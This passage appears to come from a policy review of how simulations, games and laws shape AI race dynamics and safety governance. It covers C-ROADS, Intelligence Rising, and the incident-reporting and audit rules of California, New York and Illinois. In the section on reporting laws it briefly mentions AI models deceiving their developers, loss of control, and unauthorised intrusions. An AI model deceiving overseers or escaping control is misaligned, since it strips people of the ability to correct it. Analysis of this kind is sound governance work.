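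*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain that avoids this problem. The laggard gives up one dangerous kind of technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which supports peaceful uses of nuclear technology and checks that countries do not divert it to weapons. In the example above, shared knowledge would keep the laggard about 12 months behind instead of letting it fall further back. Neither side needs perfect monitoring, and the leader has a reason to keep its word because the laggard could resume racing if the leader stopped sharing.

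Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards for being ahead are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A plausible reason is that a rival far behind poses too little threat for the leader to offer it concessions, while a rival close behind has too good a chance of winning to give up.

The bargain conflicts with Gan's result. Sharing gives the leader a reason to comply by preserving the laggard's ability to race, but that ability also lets the laggard catch up quickly if it cheats. In Gan's model, halving diffusion lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and more sharing would shorten it. Sharing only safety knowledge would avoid that danger, but it would not help the laggard resume the race. Negotiators would have to find technology that keeps the laggard able to race without giving it a fast route to the forbidden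 systems. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, by Okolo, Reis and colleagues, also combines technology transfer with limits on dangerous capabilities, although its main aim is fair access to AI for poorer countries.

### What the players leave out

The players in these models anticipate each other, unlike Richardson's states. They can refuse a treaty because they foresee its collapse, or keep one because they fear the response to cheating. This foresight, which system dynamics models usually leave out, lets Gan ask whether two countries would pay for a given amount of inspection.

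A limitation of this approach is that it treats each country as a single decision-maker with fixed preferences. Roussel and colleagues note that an American president faces an election every four years, which may favour short-term choices over the country's long-term interest. Companies with idle research chips would lobby for a restart, and voters might lose interest in a danger that had not appeared for two years. A false alarm could destroy the trust that Reddy's diagram includes as part of the system, but the inspectors in Gan's model never raise one.

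Gan's model contains stocks and flows, but its game covers one review date at a time, so the countries do not consider at month 0 that their agreement may fail at month 19. Gan notes that repeated renewal could make cooperation easier, since each side would have more future benefits to lose, or harder, if both sides expected the benefits to end soon.

The example leaves little room for such effects. If the value of cooperating fell from 2.5 to below about 2.26, the agreement could not start. Lobbying alone could lower it that far by raising the political cost of a pause from 0.2 to 0.45, even if neither country intended to cheat.

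## Simulators and games used with negotiators and policymakers

A treaty model can help only if it reaches negotiators. Kreutzer and Sterman tried to reach them in the 1980s with an arms-race workshop for students, officials and the general public. Sterman later helped develop C-ROADS, a system dynamics climate simulator that the US State Department has used to analyse countries' pledges. Its history is the best available guide to whether such tools change what negotiators do. The nearest counterparts for AI are role-playing games, in which people make the decisions and a facilitator judges the consequences.

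### From a pledge to a temperature

Countries state their climate pledges in forms that are hard to compare. *Management flight simulators to support climate negotiations* (Sterman, Fiddaman and colleagues, 2013) describes a 2009 UN meeting in Bonn where delegates struggled with a growing number of proposals, each of which seemed to have its own base year and assumptions. One negotiator asked how delegates could make any sense of the proposals.

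Suppose the United States promises that its emissions in 2020 will be 17% below their 2005 level, while China promises a 45% cut over the same period in emissions per unit of economic output. The American pledge sets a fixed level of emissions, but the level allowed by the Chinese pledge depends on economic growth. If China's economy grows by 4% a year for those 15 years, its emissions barely change, but if it grows by 8% a year, they rise by 74%.

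C-ROADS accepts pledges for up to 15 countries and blocs, in whatever form each is stated, and converts them into yearly emissions. It then tracks the carbon dioxide through a series of stocks. Emissions add to the stock in the atmosphere, and plants and the ocean absorb some of it. The carbon dioxide left in the air traps heat, which builds up in the surface water and gradually spreads into the deep ocean. The simulation covers 1850 to 2100 and takes about a second on a laptop, while the large climate models that scientists use are much too slow to run during a negotiation.

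In the model's equations, the trapped heat rises with the logarithm of the carbon dioxide concentration, and the heat that the Earth sheds to space rises in proportion to the warming. If carbon dioxide is the only influence, warming stops when the two are equal, at

ΔT = S × ln(C/C₀) / ln 2.

C is the concentration and C₀ its pre-industrial level. S is the climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. C-ROADS sets S to 3 °C unless the user changes it.

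A crude version of the whole chain can be calculated by hand. Suppose the world emits 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and nature removes a constant 20 billion, both roughly the real figures. The concentration starts at 425 parts per million (ppm), compared with 280 before industrialisation, and each extra 7.8 billion tonnes adds 1 ppm.

| Pledge | Emissions in year 30 (billion tonnes) | Concentration in year 30 (ppm) | Eventual warming at that concentration |
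|---|---|---|---|
| Hold emissions steady | 40 | 502 | 2.5 °C |
| Halve them gradually over 30 years | 20 | 463 | 2.2 °C |
| Halve them at once | 20 | 425 | 1.8 °C |

Halving emissions gradually causes more warming than halving them immediately, even though annual emissions end at the same level, because the extra gas emitted during the gradual cut accumulates in the atmosphere. During that cut, the atmospheric concentration rises every year even as emissions fall.

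Many people expect greenhouse gas concentrations to fall along with emissions. According to Sterman and colleagues, even people with strong technical training make this kind of mistake, including about bathtubs and bank accounts. More facts about the climate therefore don't correct it, so the designers have users practice by trying out policies on a simulator and seeing what happens, much as pilots do. Negotiators seem to need this practice too. In 2008 Christiana Figueres, then Costa Rica's lead negotiator and later head of the UN climate secretariat, told the designers of "a dangerous void of understanding" about the consequences of the parties' unwillingness to act.

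C-ROADS improves on the crude version mainly by allowing natural carbon uptake to change. The ocean holds about 60 times as much carbon as the pre-industrial atmosphere did, but its chemistry makes it absorb added carbon as if it held only six times as much. Warming also weakens uptake by plants and seawater, which leaves more carbon dioxide in the air and causes more warming. In one high-emissions scenario, this reinforcing loop adds 42 ppm of carbon dioxide by 2100.

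### Copenhagen, Paris and the difference between use and influence

Climate Interactive's *C-ROADS Technical Reference* traces the model to Tom Fiddaman's graduate research under Sterman in the 1990s. The model became available as software in 2009. That December, governments met in Copenhagen but failed to agree on a binding treaty and made voluntary pledges instead.

The evidence that officials used C-ROADS is fairly good. Sterman and colleagues report that the office of the US special envoy for climate change used it to analyse the proposals that countries made in the UN talks, in a forum of major economies and in smaller negotiations. The State Department also learned to run the model by itself, which is stronger evidence than attendance at a demonstration, since an office rarely trains its staff on a tool it finds useless. Jones, Fiddaman and colleagues, in *C-ROADS Climate Simulation*,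 add that the Chinese government used it "at the top levels". All of these accounts come from the people who built the model.

It is much harder to establish whether the simulator influenced anyone. Its designers described these official users two or three years after it appeared, so their account is better evidence of how governments examined the Copenhagen pledges afterwards than of how they arrived at them. Sterman (2012), in *Climate Interactive*, wrote that the pledges fell well short of what was needed and that emissions had reached record levels despite the recession. The simulator may have achieved nothing, or the pledges might have been even weaker without it. To find out, a researcher would need to know a delegation's position before and after it ran the simulator, or to compare delegations that had the simulator with similar ones that did not.

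Climate Interactive and its partners run a role-play called World Climate, in which ordinary people negotiate as national delegations and C-ROADS calculates the result. Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues (2018) report in *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* that, in their experience, the first round of pledges always falls short of the 2 °C goal. It often resembles the real pledges made for the 2015 Paris conference, with warming of about 3.3 °C by 2100.

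World Climate players who have not yet seen any output from the simulator reach roughly the same result as the professional negotiators in Paris, who met six years after the simulator became available. The players may not understand how emissions accumulate, but that explains Paris poorly, because the shortfall there was public knowledge. The negotiators had to answer to industries and voters at home, while a player who wants a steeper cut only has to ask the facilitator to enter a different number.

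### A mock climate summit and what it did to the players

In a World Climate session, a facilitator playing a senior UN official divides the players into six delegations: the United States, the European Union, China, India, other developed nations and other developing nations. Each delegation gets a briefing memo and must decide when its emissions will stop growing, when they will start to fall and how fast. It also decides what to do about forests, and how much to pay into a fund for poorer countries or ask from it. After the delegations negotiate, a speaker from each announces its pledge, the facilitator enters the numbers into the model, and the projected temperature appears on the screen. Players are often surprised at how little they have achieved. The facilitator uses the model to show them why, and they negotiate again.

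Rooney-Varga and colleagues surveyed participants before and after 39 sessions held in eight countries between September 2015 and October 2017. The sessions had 2,042 participants, aged from 11 to over 75. The researchers combined the survey answers into scores for knowledge of climate change, emotional engagement, desire to learn more and intention to act.

All of these rose by statistically significant amounts, and players felt more hope and more urgency. The gains were just as large among Americans who oppose government regulation of markets, among whom climate change denial is relatively common. This is the most encouraging result in the study for anyone who wants to use such games with politicians of different parties.

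In a sample this large, even a small change can be statistically significant. If all 2,042 people had answered both surveys independently, an average change of about 4% of a standard deviation would have been enough. Their answers were not independent, however, because people in the same room persuade one another. Every session used World Climate, so the study has no comparison group that heard a lecture or played a different game. Some participants volunteered, while others attended as a required part of a course. The researchers checked whether this, or people's option to decline to answer, might have biased the results. Three of the study's nine authors, Sterman, Travis Franck and Andrew Jones, also co-wrote the 2013 description of the simulator.

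The surveys measured what people said they intended to do, and most players were students or members of the public, so the results cannot show how a minister would act a year later.

Players who came to feel more urgency also became more eager to learn and act, but gains in knowledge were not associated with this change. If urgency is what motivates people, a game with inaccurate rules could motivate them as well as an accurate one. C-ROADS is based on climate physics, so the alarm it causes is at least about a real problem. A game about AI has no comparable scientific basis, and its persuasiveness is not evidence that it is accurate.

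### Intelligence Rising

The best-documented AI game, Intelligence Rising, began in 2017 as an unstructured exercise at the universities of Oxford and Cambridge. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, by Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, describes it as a way to train AI developers and policy professionals and to explore how the technology might develop. The game now has five versions for different audiences, according to the *Intelligence Rising* page of CSER, the Cambridge centre where much of the work took place.

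Four teams usually play, two as states, such as China, and two as technology companies, such as Google. Each turn, every team secretly chooses two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and divides its research effort among the branches of a "technology tree". The designers drew this tree in advance to show which advances depend on others. The facilitator then reveals all the choices at once, works out the consequences, and tracks each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power.

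*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. Its data are the recollections of the game's three senior facilitators, whom an expert interviewer questioned systematically.

The facilitators reported that companies generally end up racing. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) relays their finding that firms stress safety to governments but often neglect it internally. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative system. In many games, players also negotiate international agreements that prove fragile. Cutting off the chip supply slows AI but doesn't stop it, and makes the simulated world less stable.

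The use of force is the most interesting of these results because the equations allow for so little of it. In Gan's model, a country that falls behind can only race or wait. In Wilmes's, sabotage is usually by the leader against its challenger. Human players thought of attacking the leader, which suggests that a treaty model without that option may omit a reason leaders would want a treaty.

### Exercises at RAND, and a crisis with two real sides

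RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says it has run hundreds of simulations with policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners. In its "Day After AGI" series, a facilitator plays the president's national security adviser and presents a crisis that is also a step towards a world transformed by AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the aim as learning how the United States should prepare.

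*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of another scenario. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president, and had to recommend a response. An exercise like this can reveal that officials disagree about what is happening, or that nobody knows who has the authority to act. It is less suited to studying an arms race, because all the players are on the same side. As with C-ROADS, hundreds of sessions are good evidence of use, but they cannot show that any policy changed.

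It also matters who plays the rival. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation, which Swaine helped organise, between an American team and a Chinese team. The American team believed they were signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw their actions as preparations for combat.

None of the arms-race models would have produced this misunderstanding. In Kreutzer's workshop and Wilmes's simulation, a state can misjudge the size of its rival's arsenal by some percentage. Here, the Chinese team read the signal differently from the Americans, and a move meant to lower tension raised it. In Richardson's terms, the effect had the opposite sign from the one the Americans expected. A game in which Americans play China might miss such a misunderstanding, since all the players would read the signal in much the same way.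 However, one simulation cannot show how often real governments misread each other like this.

### When the designers write the rules

Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe Intelligence Rising as a game about conditions that resemble a race, and one of its purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks. It is therefore unsurprising that players race and that catastrophes happen. In one version, a team wins if it safely develops a transformative technology or keeps a large enough lead in one kind of power for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or somebody builds the technology without enough safety work. These rules reward being ahead, much as the prize does in the race experiments with fixed payoffs.

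Even the limit of two policy actions could shape the results, because a government that uses one on its rival and the other on its economy has none left for safety. The designers chose the limit to make attention scarce, as it is in real governments, but nobody knows whether two is the right number.

A result is more informative when the rules allow players to avoid it. The game does not force a company to promise safety in public and neglect it in private. If group after group does this anyway, the temptation is at least strong enough for people to notice it within a few hours. That does not amount to a forecast, and the facilitators may remember dramatic games better than dull ones. Three of the study's four authors also helped design the game.

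Facilitators could easily collect better evidence by recording every session and counting how often each outcome occurs. They could also give half of the groups four policy actions instead of two, and see whether those groups still put other priorities ahead of safety. Gruetzemacher and colleagues left Intelligence Rising's effect on its participants to later work, so their study has no equivalent of the World Climate surveys.

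### Why climate is the easier case

Given historical emissions, C-ROADS reproduces measured carbon dioxide concentrations since 1850 with an average error of 0.63%, and measured global temperature with a typical error of 0.13 °C. Its temperature projections for 2100 differ from those of the large climate models by less than 0.1 °C on average. The designers calibrated C-ROADS to such models, so this agreement is not independent evidence of its accuracy, but it does mean that a delegate who accepts mainstream climate science has little reason to reject the simulator.

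Negotiators from different countries can use the same climate simulator because they all measure carbon dioxide in tonnes. AI capability, trust between governments and the credibility of a treaty have no accepted units, which is why critics object that the pausing model is falsely precise.

C-ROADS also leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is predicting what countries will promise and whether they will keep their promises. Users supply the pledges, and the model calculates the physical consequences. Models of AI competition, by contrast, are meant to calculate how governments and companies will behave.

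An AI simulator with the same modest scope would take pledges about chips and calculate how much computing power each country would hold in later years. These quantities can be measured in chips, operations per second and megawatts. The simulator would have to stop before predicting what AI systems could do with that computing power, or become much more speculative.

### The case for a rough shared model

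Rough numbers may still be good enough for ranking policies. Even in climate science, the sensitivity S is uncertain. The gradual halving of emissions in the table leads to about 1.5 °C of warming if S is 2 °C instead of 3 °C, and about 3.3 °C if S is 4.5 °C. But whatever the value of S, an immediate halving leads to less warming than a gradual one, and a gradual one leads to less than no cut. Delegates who disagree about S can therefore agree on the order of the options.

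Some questions about AI can also be answered without settling disputed estimates. Freezing the total number of chips restrains computing power more than freezing yearly purchases at a level above what is needed to replace old chips, however capable the chips turn out to be. Negotiators could disagree about whether computing power doubles every three months or every six months and still learn that, on Gan's other assumptions, a 36-month pause would not last.

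A shared model can also help people see where they disagree. C-ROADS lets users change its assumptions and rerun it immediately, so a delegation that distrusts a number can test whether changing it makes a significant difference to the results. Kreutzer and Sterman also invited participants in their workshop to correct assumptions.

A model is less certain to help when the ranking of policies depends on something it leaves out. Wilmes's model, for example, leaves out the anger that sabotage would cause, so a delegation could adjust every input and never learn that this anger might change her ranking. If both delegations rely on the same model, they may both overlook what it omits. Swaine's two teams discovered what they had overlooked because each came with its own understanding of the crisis.

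## What the models change in the design of laws and treaties

A legislature can alter delays and feedback loops in these models by deciding how soon a company must report an accident, who checks the company's claims, and what happens when a danger exceeds an agreed level. It cannot set most of the models' quantities, such as how strongly one government reacts to another's data centres.

Experts expect safeguards to reduce the danger of AI racing. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds and showed them one another's reasoning between rounds. Without added safeguards, the experts on average put the chance that competition would cause a catastrophe within five years at 16.6%. A catastrophe meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With practical safeguards, their estimate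 was between 5% and 10%. These figures record what the experts believe, and they do not show which safeguard would reduce the risk.

### Reporting incidents sooner

Governments cannot respond to an accident they have not heard about, so slow reporting adds delay to every balancing loop that runs from harm to regulation. California, New York and Illinois now set reporting deadlines for developers of frontier models, which their laws define by the computing power used in training. The details come from the text of California's SB 53 as Counsel Stack reproduces it, the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

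| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| What starts the main clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that it happened, or having facts that support a reasonable belief | Having facts that support a reasonable belief |
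| Yearly public summary of incidents | From 2027 | From 2028 | From 2029 |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |

The 12 days between the two main deadlines matter little for slow processes. They are about 1.5% of the 27 months between an incident and a rule that slows AI in the earlier example. But they matter a great deal if the harm is spreading, since damage that doubles every two days grows 64-fold in 12 days. Some harm spreads widely before either deadline. The WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in a single day in 2017, according to *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues for the British think tank Chatham House.

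The deadline for a report can depend more on which event starts the reporting period than on how many days the period lasts. Suppose a company's logs give it good reason to suspect an incident on day 0, but its engineers confirm it only on day 20. In New York, the report would be due by day 3. In California, it would not be due until day 35 if the company treats confirmation as discovery.

Neither deadline applies unless an event meets the narrow legal definition of a critical safety incident. In New York and Illinois, loss of control of a model or theft of its weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer can also count if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The four unauthorised intrusions that Anthropic reported in 2026 would therefore probably not have qualified unless they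 involved such deception. In terms of the pausing model, a shorter deadline reduces the delay on the first step, but fewer incidents get past that step when the definition is narrow.

The reports also go to officials, not the public. California exempts them from its public records law and publishes only an anonymised yearly summary. Voters may learn up to a year later what an agency knew within days, so these deadlines do little to speed up the part of the loop that runs through public concern. They could still speed up officials' response, but the penalties in New York and Illinois are fines for breaking the reporting and publication rules, which would not stop a dangerous model.

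The proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would let officials learn about some dangers without waiting for an accident. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a federal testing programme, run by the Department of Energy, before deploying those systems. However, testing before release does not cover what a company does with a model internally. New York and Illinois partly address this by requiring large developers to send the state a quarterly summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

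None of these laws has a record long enough to show whether faster reporting leads to faster action. Even California's first yearly summary is not due until 2027, and it will count incidents without showing what would have happened under a different deadline.

### What an auditor can see

Rivals in the arms-race models build too much because they misjudge each other, and developers in the evolutionary models cut corners when nobody can catch them. Independent observation addresses both problems. Under the Illinois law, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer then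 has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

The Illinois audit checks compliance with the part of the law on safety frameworks (DLA Piper, 2026), but each developer writes its own framework. According to the California Assembly's analysis of SB 53, on which Illinois based much of its law, the bill sets no particular standards for what developers disclose. An auditor should report a company that promises to test its models monthly but tests them quarterly, but the company can avoid this by rewriting its framework to promise quarterly tests. This is the eroding goals archetype, and a compliance audit cannot stop it. The law's main defence is that a company must publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days, so outsiders can at least see when it lowers its standard.

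Good evidence on audits comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their emissions, and those firms often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published an experiment in 2013 in which some factories instead had randomly assigned auditors. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited polluted less.

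Illinois has adopted only part of that design. Its law bars fees that depend on the audit's result, but the developer still selects and pays the auditor, who has an incentive to keep the contract. Assigning auditors from a pool and rechecking a sample of their work would bring the law closer to the design that evidence supports. More frequent audits would also help. With yearly audits, a breach that begins at a random time continues for six months on average before the next audit, and in that time a capability that grows 50% a year grows by 22%.

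### Responses agreed in advance

Passing a new law took 12 of the 27 months in the earlier example, more than any other step. A government can remove most of that delay by deciding beforehand what it will do if a measurable danger appears. Banking has rules of this kind, so regulators don't have to negotiate a new one for each bank. Wilkinson and colleagues write that after the financial crisis of 2007–08, regulators began to score the world's largest banks, and that a bank whose score passes a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and has to hold more capital.

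The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, is a precedent among states. Its parties can tighten the schedule for a chemical that the treaty already covers through a procedure called adjustment. They try to reach consensus, but as a last resort a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes most of the developing and most of the developed countries that vote. The new schedule binds every party about six months after formal notice, and no national parliament has to ratify it. Expert panels review the science at least every four years, which gives the parties a regular occasion to act.

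The parties soon used the procedure to tighten the treaty's limits. The original treaty required developed countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons by the end of the century. In 1990 the parties changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Adding a new group of chemicals requires an amendment, which countries do have to ratify. A full draft of the Kigali Amendment on hydrofluorocarbons existed for years before governments were ready to agree to it in 2016, and it did not enter into force until 2019.

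The adjustment procedure shortens the path to a decision but does not trigger one automatically. It suits AI treaties because the capacity-limiter model implies that one strong rule is not enough if growth continues. But a four-year review cycle would be far too slow. *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) cites estimates that the computing power used to train AI models grew four- to fivefold each year between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, it would grow 256- to 625-fold in four years.

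A trigger also needs a measurable quantity, which is harder to find for AI than for chemicals sold by the tonne. All three state laws use a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. At the growth rate that Kolt and colleagues cite, a developer whose largest model used a tenth of that would exceed the threshold in about a year and a half. More efficient methods also let developers reach a given ability with less computing power, so a dangerous model could eventually stay below the threshold. The simulated cap on weapon autonomy worked best when it applied from the start, which is a reason to set triggers early, but an early trigger may never take effect if it is based on the wrong quantity.

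How much evidence a trigger should require depends partly on the cost of waiting for more. Kolt and colleagues argue that regulators should sometimes act on incomplete information, because the cost of waiting can multiply while the cost of acting early usually just adds up. Suppose a fault in a widely used AI system has a 10% chance of being dangerous and costs $5 million to repair. If the fault is dangerous, the damage is $1 million now and doubles every month until the repair. Repairing it at once costs $5.1 million on average. Waiting six months to be certain, then repairing it only if it is dangerous, costs $6.9 million on average. If the damage instead grew by $1 million a month, waiting would cost only $1.2 million. The result also depends on how long certainty takes. Even with monthly doubling, waiting would cost only $2.1 million if four months were enough.

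### Slowing the exchange between rivals

In the arms-race models, states overshoot when they act on old information, and each round of the race is weaker when they respond gradually. A treaty should therefore get information to governments faster and give them more time before they have to respond. Advance notification does both. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches, so that neither would mistake a test for an attack. An AI treaty could require similar notice before a training run above an agreed size.

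Hotlines serve the same purpose once something has gone wrong. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up after the Cuban missile crisis, and Wilkinson and colleagues recommend AI hotlines between leaders and between technical experts. They also suggest that middle powers such as Switzerland, Singapore and Qatar could provide neutral venues for talks. New York law has a small domestic version, which requires large developers to give the state a primary, secondary and tertiary contact for official inquiries, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*.

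The evidence that such measures prevent escalation is weak. The Moscow–Washington hotline has existed since 1963 without a nuclear war, but there is no way to know whether one would have happened without it. Informal contacts between companies and Britain's new cyber security centre helped contain WannaCry, but everyone involved wanted the same outcome. Rivals may also misread what they hear over a hotline, as the Chinese team misread American signals in Swaine's crisis simulation.

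Slowing the response can also weaken a treaty. If two countries promised to wait a month after detecting a breach, so that a mediator could investigate, the leader would have a month less to react. In Gan's main example, the agreement would then fail around month 15 of the pause instead of month 19. The waiting period is still worthwhile if false alarms are common and cheating is rare. Gan's inspectors never raise a false alarm, so the model shows only the drawback of waiting.

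### Whether a treaty needs a crisis first

These provisions depend on governments wanting an agreement, and Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the most powerful ones do not. In their account, American leaders see no reason to restrain their own industry through a treaty when they could regulate it at home, and China cannot accept inspectors who look inside its models. Wilkinson and colleagues think better summits will not change this, and that fast progress may become possible only after a crisis makes the consequences of doing nothing too serious to ignore.

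Their first precedent is the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. By that September, governments had adopted binding conventions on early notification of nuclear accidents and on emergency assistance, cooperation that Cold War tension had blocked for years. They could negotiate through the International Atomic Energy Agency, which already existed and had issued guidelines on reporting accidents the year before. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, and to tougher international capital rules for banks. Existing central banks and finance ministries led the response.

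Wilkinson and colleagues conclude from the 2008 financial crisis and two other cases that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules when the harm is undeniable and affects all the major powers, experts in the field already have authority, and institutions for coordination already exist. Governments can prepare some of this in advance. The paper recommends drafting treaties in separate modules, so that negotiators can choose the parts that fit the emergency. It also recommends giving national AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, a formal role in a crisis. Governments would have emergency powers that take effect under defined conditions and remain subject to the courts, and developers would build in ways to shut their systems down.

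The proposal assumes that the political step in the feedback loop will be slow until a shock arrives, and it shortens the steps after the political one. The Kigali draft and the nuclear guidelines support this approach because they let governments move quickly once they were willing. They give less support to the idea that a crisis produces restraint. The 1986 conventions required countries to report accidents and help one another, but did not limit how many reactors they could build.

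The case selection also limits the conclusion. Wilkinson and colleagues chose their three main cases to represent different kinds of response, and one of them, the COVID-19 pandemic, is a failure. Governments blamed each other, competed for vaccines and disputed the disease's origin. More than seven million people died by official counts, yet the pandemic led to few lasting international arrangements for similar threats. WannaCry changed British institutions far more than international ones. The historical record therefore supports preparing for a crisis, but it cannot show how often crises lead to treaties.

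### When a crisis feeds the race

An AI crisis might resemble the pandemic more than Chernobyl. A successful attack by an AI system, even an unintended one, would also show what such a system can do, and some governments would conclude that they needed a better system, whereas the Chernobyl meltdown did not demonstrate a capability that other governments wanted.

Roussel and colleagues' game shows how the two effects can offset each other. Suppose two equal states rate the harm from losing control of superintelligence at 5 times the value of winning safely, and expect the loser of the race to keep 30% of that value. With the 15% risk of catastrophe from the main example, racing and pausing are both stable. Pausing becomes the only stable outcome if the harm rating rises above a threshold of 5.9, so a disaster that raises it to 7 would be enough. But if the disaster also convinces both states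 that the winner will take everything, the threshold rises to 8.9. Racing then remains stable, and the outcome still depends on whether the states trust each other.

A crisis can also reduce that trust. In Reddy's diagram, insecurity feeds both the race and the decline of shared rules, and a disaster of disputed origin would raise insecurity at once. Governments can order more chips or restrict exports within weeks, as Washington's June order against Anthropic's models showed, while even the fast negotiations after Chernobyl took months. The reinforcing loops may already have operated for several months by the time diplomats meet.

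Joint investigation may therefore be the most valuable preparation the Chatham House paper lists. If experts from several countries agree beforehand how to examine an AI accident and share the evidence, each government will find it harder to blame its rival by default. The paper treats this work mainly as a task for allies, who already exchange intelligence. Allies can produce a common account quickly, but China would have little reason to accept it, and the race between the two sides would continue. A channel that includes both Washington and Beijing would be slower and less candid, but it would address the rivalry that matters most.

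Wilkinson and colleagues call their approach "explicitly second-best". Governments can adopt domestic reporting and audits without a rival's consent, so they do not have to wait for a crisis. The resulting records would help investigators if one came.

### Testing a rule before adopting it

Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that governments should treat a new AI rule as a hypothesis and first test it in simulations, including system dynamics models. Companies adapt to rules, often in ways that satisfy the text but defeat its purpose. In Paz's invented example, a regulator requires bias audits for high-risk hiring software, and companies respond by splitting the software into components, each too minor to count as high-risk. Every audit finds compliance even though the components discriminate when they work together, so audits can create a false sense of control.

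Incident reporting could fail in a similar way. Suppose companies notice 80 of every 100 incidents and report 70% of those on time, so the state hears of 56. A shorter deadline and higher fines then raise the reported share to 95%, but some companies monitor their models less closely, and only 55 incidents are noticed. The state now hears of 52, even though the compliance rate is much higher. New York's "reasonable belief" standard would not prevent this, because a company that has not looked for incidents has no facts on which to base a belief. A drafter who simulated the rule might add a duty to monitor before the legislature voted.

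A simulation can reveal such a response only if the modeller thinks to include it among the companies' options. Paz values simulation for exposing unintended consequences, not for prediction, but the same limit applies to that more modest use. Asking the companies' compliance staff how they would respond could reveal as much as the first version of the model.

Planners face deep uncertainty when experts cannot agree on the model or the probabilities. They start with exploratory modelling of the kind Wilmes used, then prefer a policy that does acceptably well in most futures over one that is best in a single forecast. They also list signs to watch for and the policy changes each should prompt. For the three state laws, planners might test a fixed computing threshold against different rates of improvement in training methods and report how soon it would miss dangerous models at each rate.

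*From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) argues more broadly that regulators should borrow such methods from fields with long experience of complex systems, such as public health, but acknowledges that the methods transfer imperfectly. One obstacle is that AI, unlike climate, lacks agreed measurements.

No system dynamics model is known to have shaped the text of an AI law or treaty. In December 2025, Paz still counted simulation among the most underused tools in AI governance. California's SB 53 instead followed a policy blueprint from the governor that favoured gathering evidence over strict controls, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. SB 53 set a 15-day reporting deadline, replacing the 72 hours in an earlier bill that the governor vetoed. New York and Illinois returned to 72 hours but otherwise kept close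 to what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the same core regulatory template. These deadlines resulted from bargaining between legislators, governors and industry, so their resemblance to the models' recommendations is not evidence that either is right.

### Rules that change, and who gets to change them

The three laws provide for revision. According to Fisher Phillips, California will review key definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can change them. In Illinois, a state agency will recommend updates each year from 2029. New York goes further and lets a new office add some reporting requirements without waiting for a legislative vote.

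Critics of such flexibility worry that it gives lobbyists more chances to weaken the rules. If industry had a 10% chance of weakening a rule at each yearly review, the chance of it succeeding at least once in ten years would be 65%. With reviews every five years, it would be 19%. Industry has the money to keep trying. Its spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than half in the four years to 2025, to $175 million a year, according to Chatham House. Regulators, meanwhile, still depend largely on what companies choose to tell them.

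Rules that change easily are also harder to rely on. A company may not invest in a safety laboratory if the requirement for one could be withdrawn. Kolt and colleagues include in their survey of existing frameworks President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report to the government. A president can revise such an order at will, and President Trump revoked this one within 15 months.

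Lobbying can weaken fixed rules too. France and Germany got the EU to weaken the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models before the Act became law, and European lawmakers later delayed parts of it. Kolt and colleagues point out that waiting for more evidence before adopting any rule lets companies that want to avoid regulation keep asking for more studies. Without a scheduled review, an unchanged rule can also become useless, as a fixed computing threshold may.

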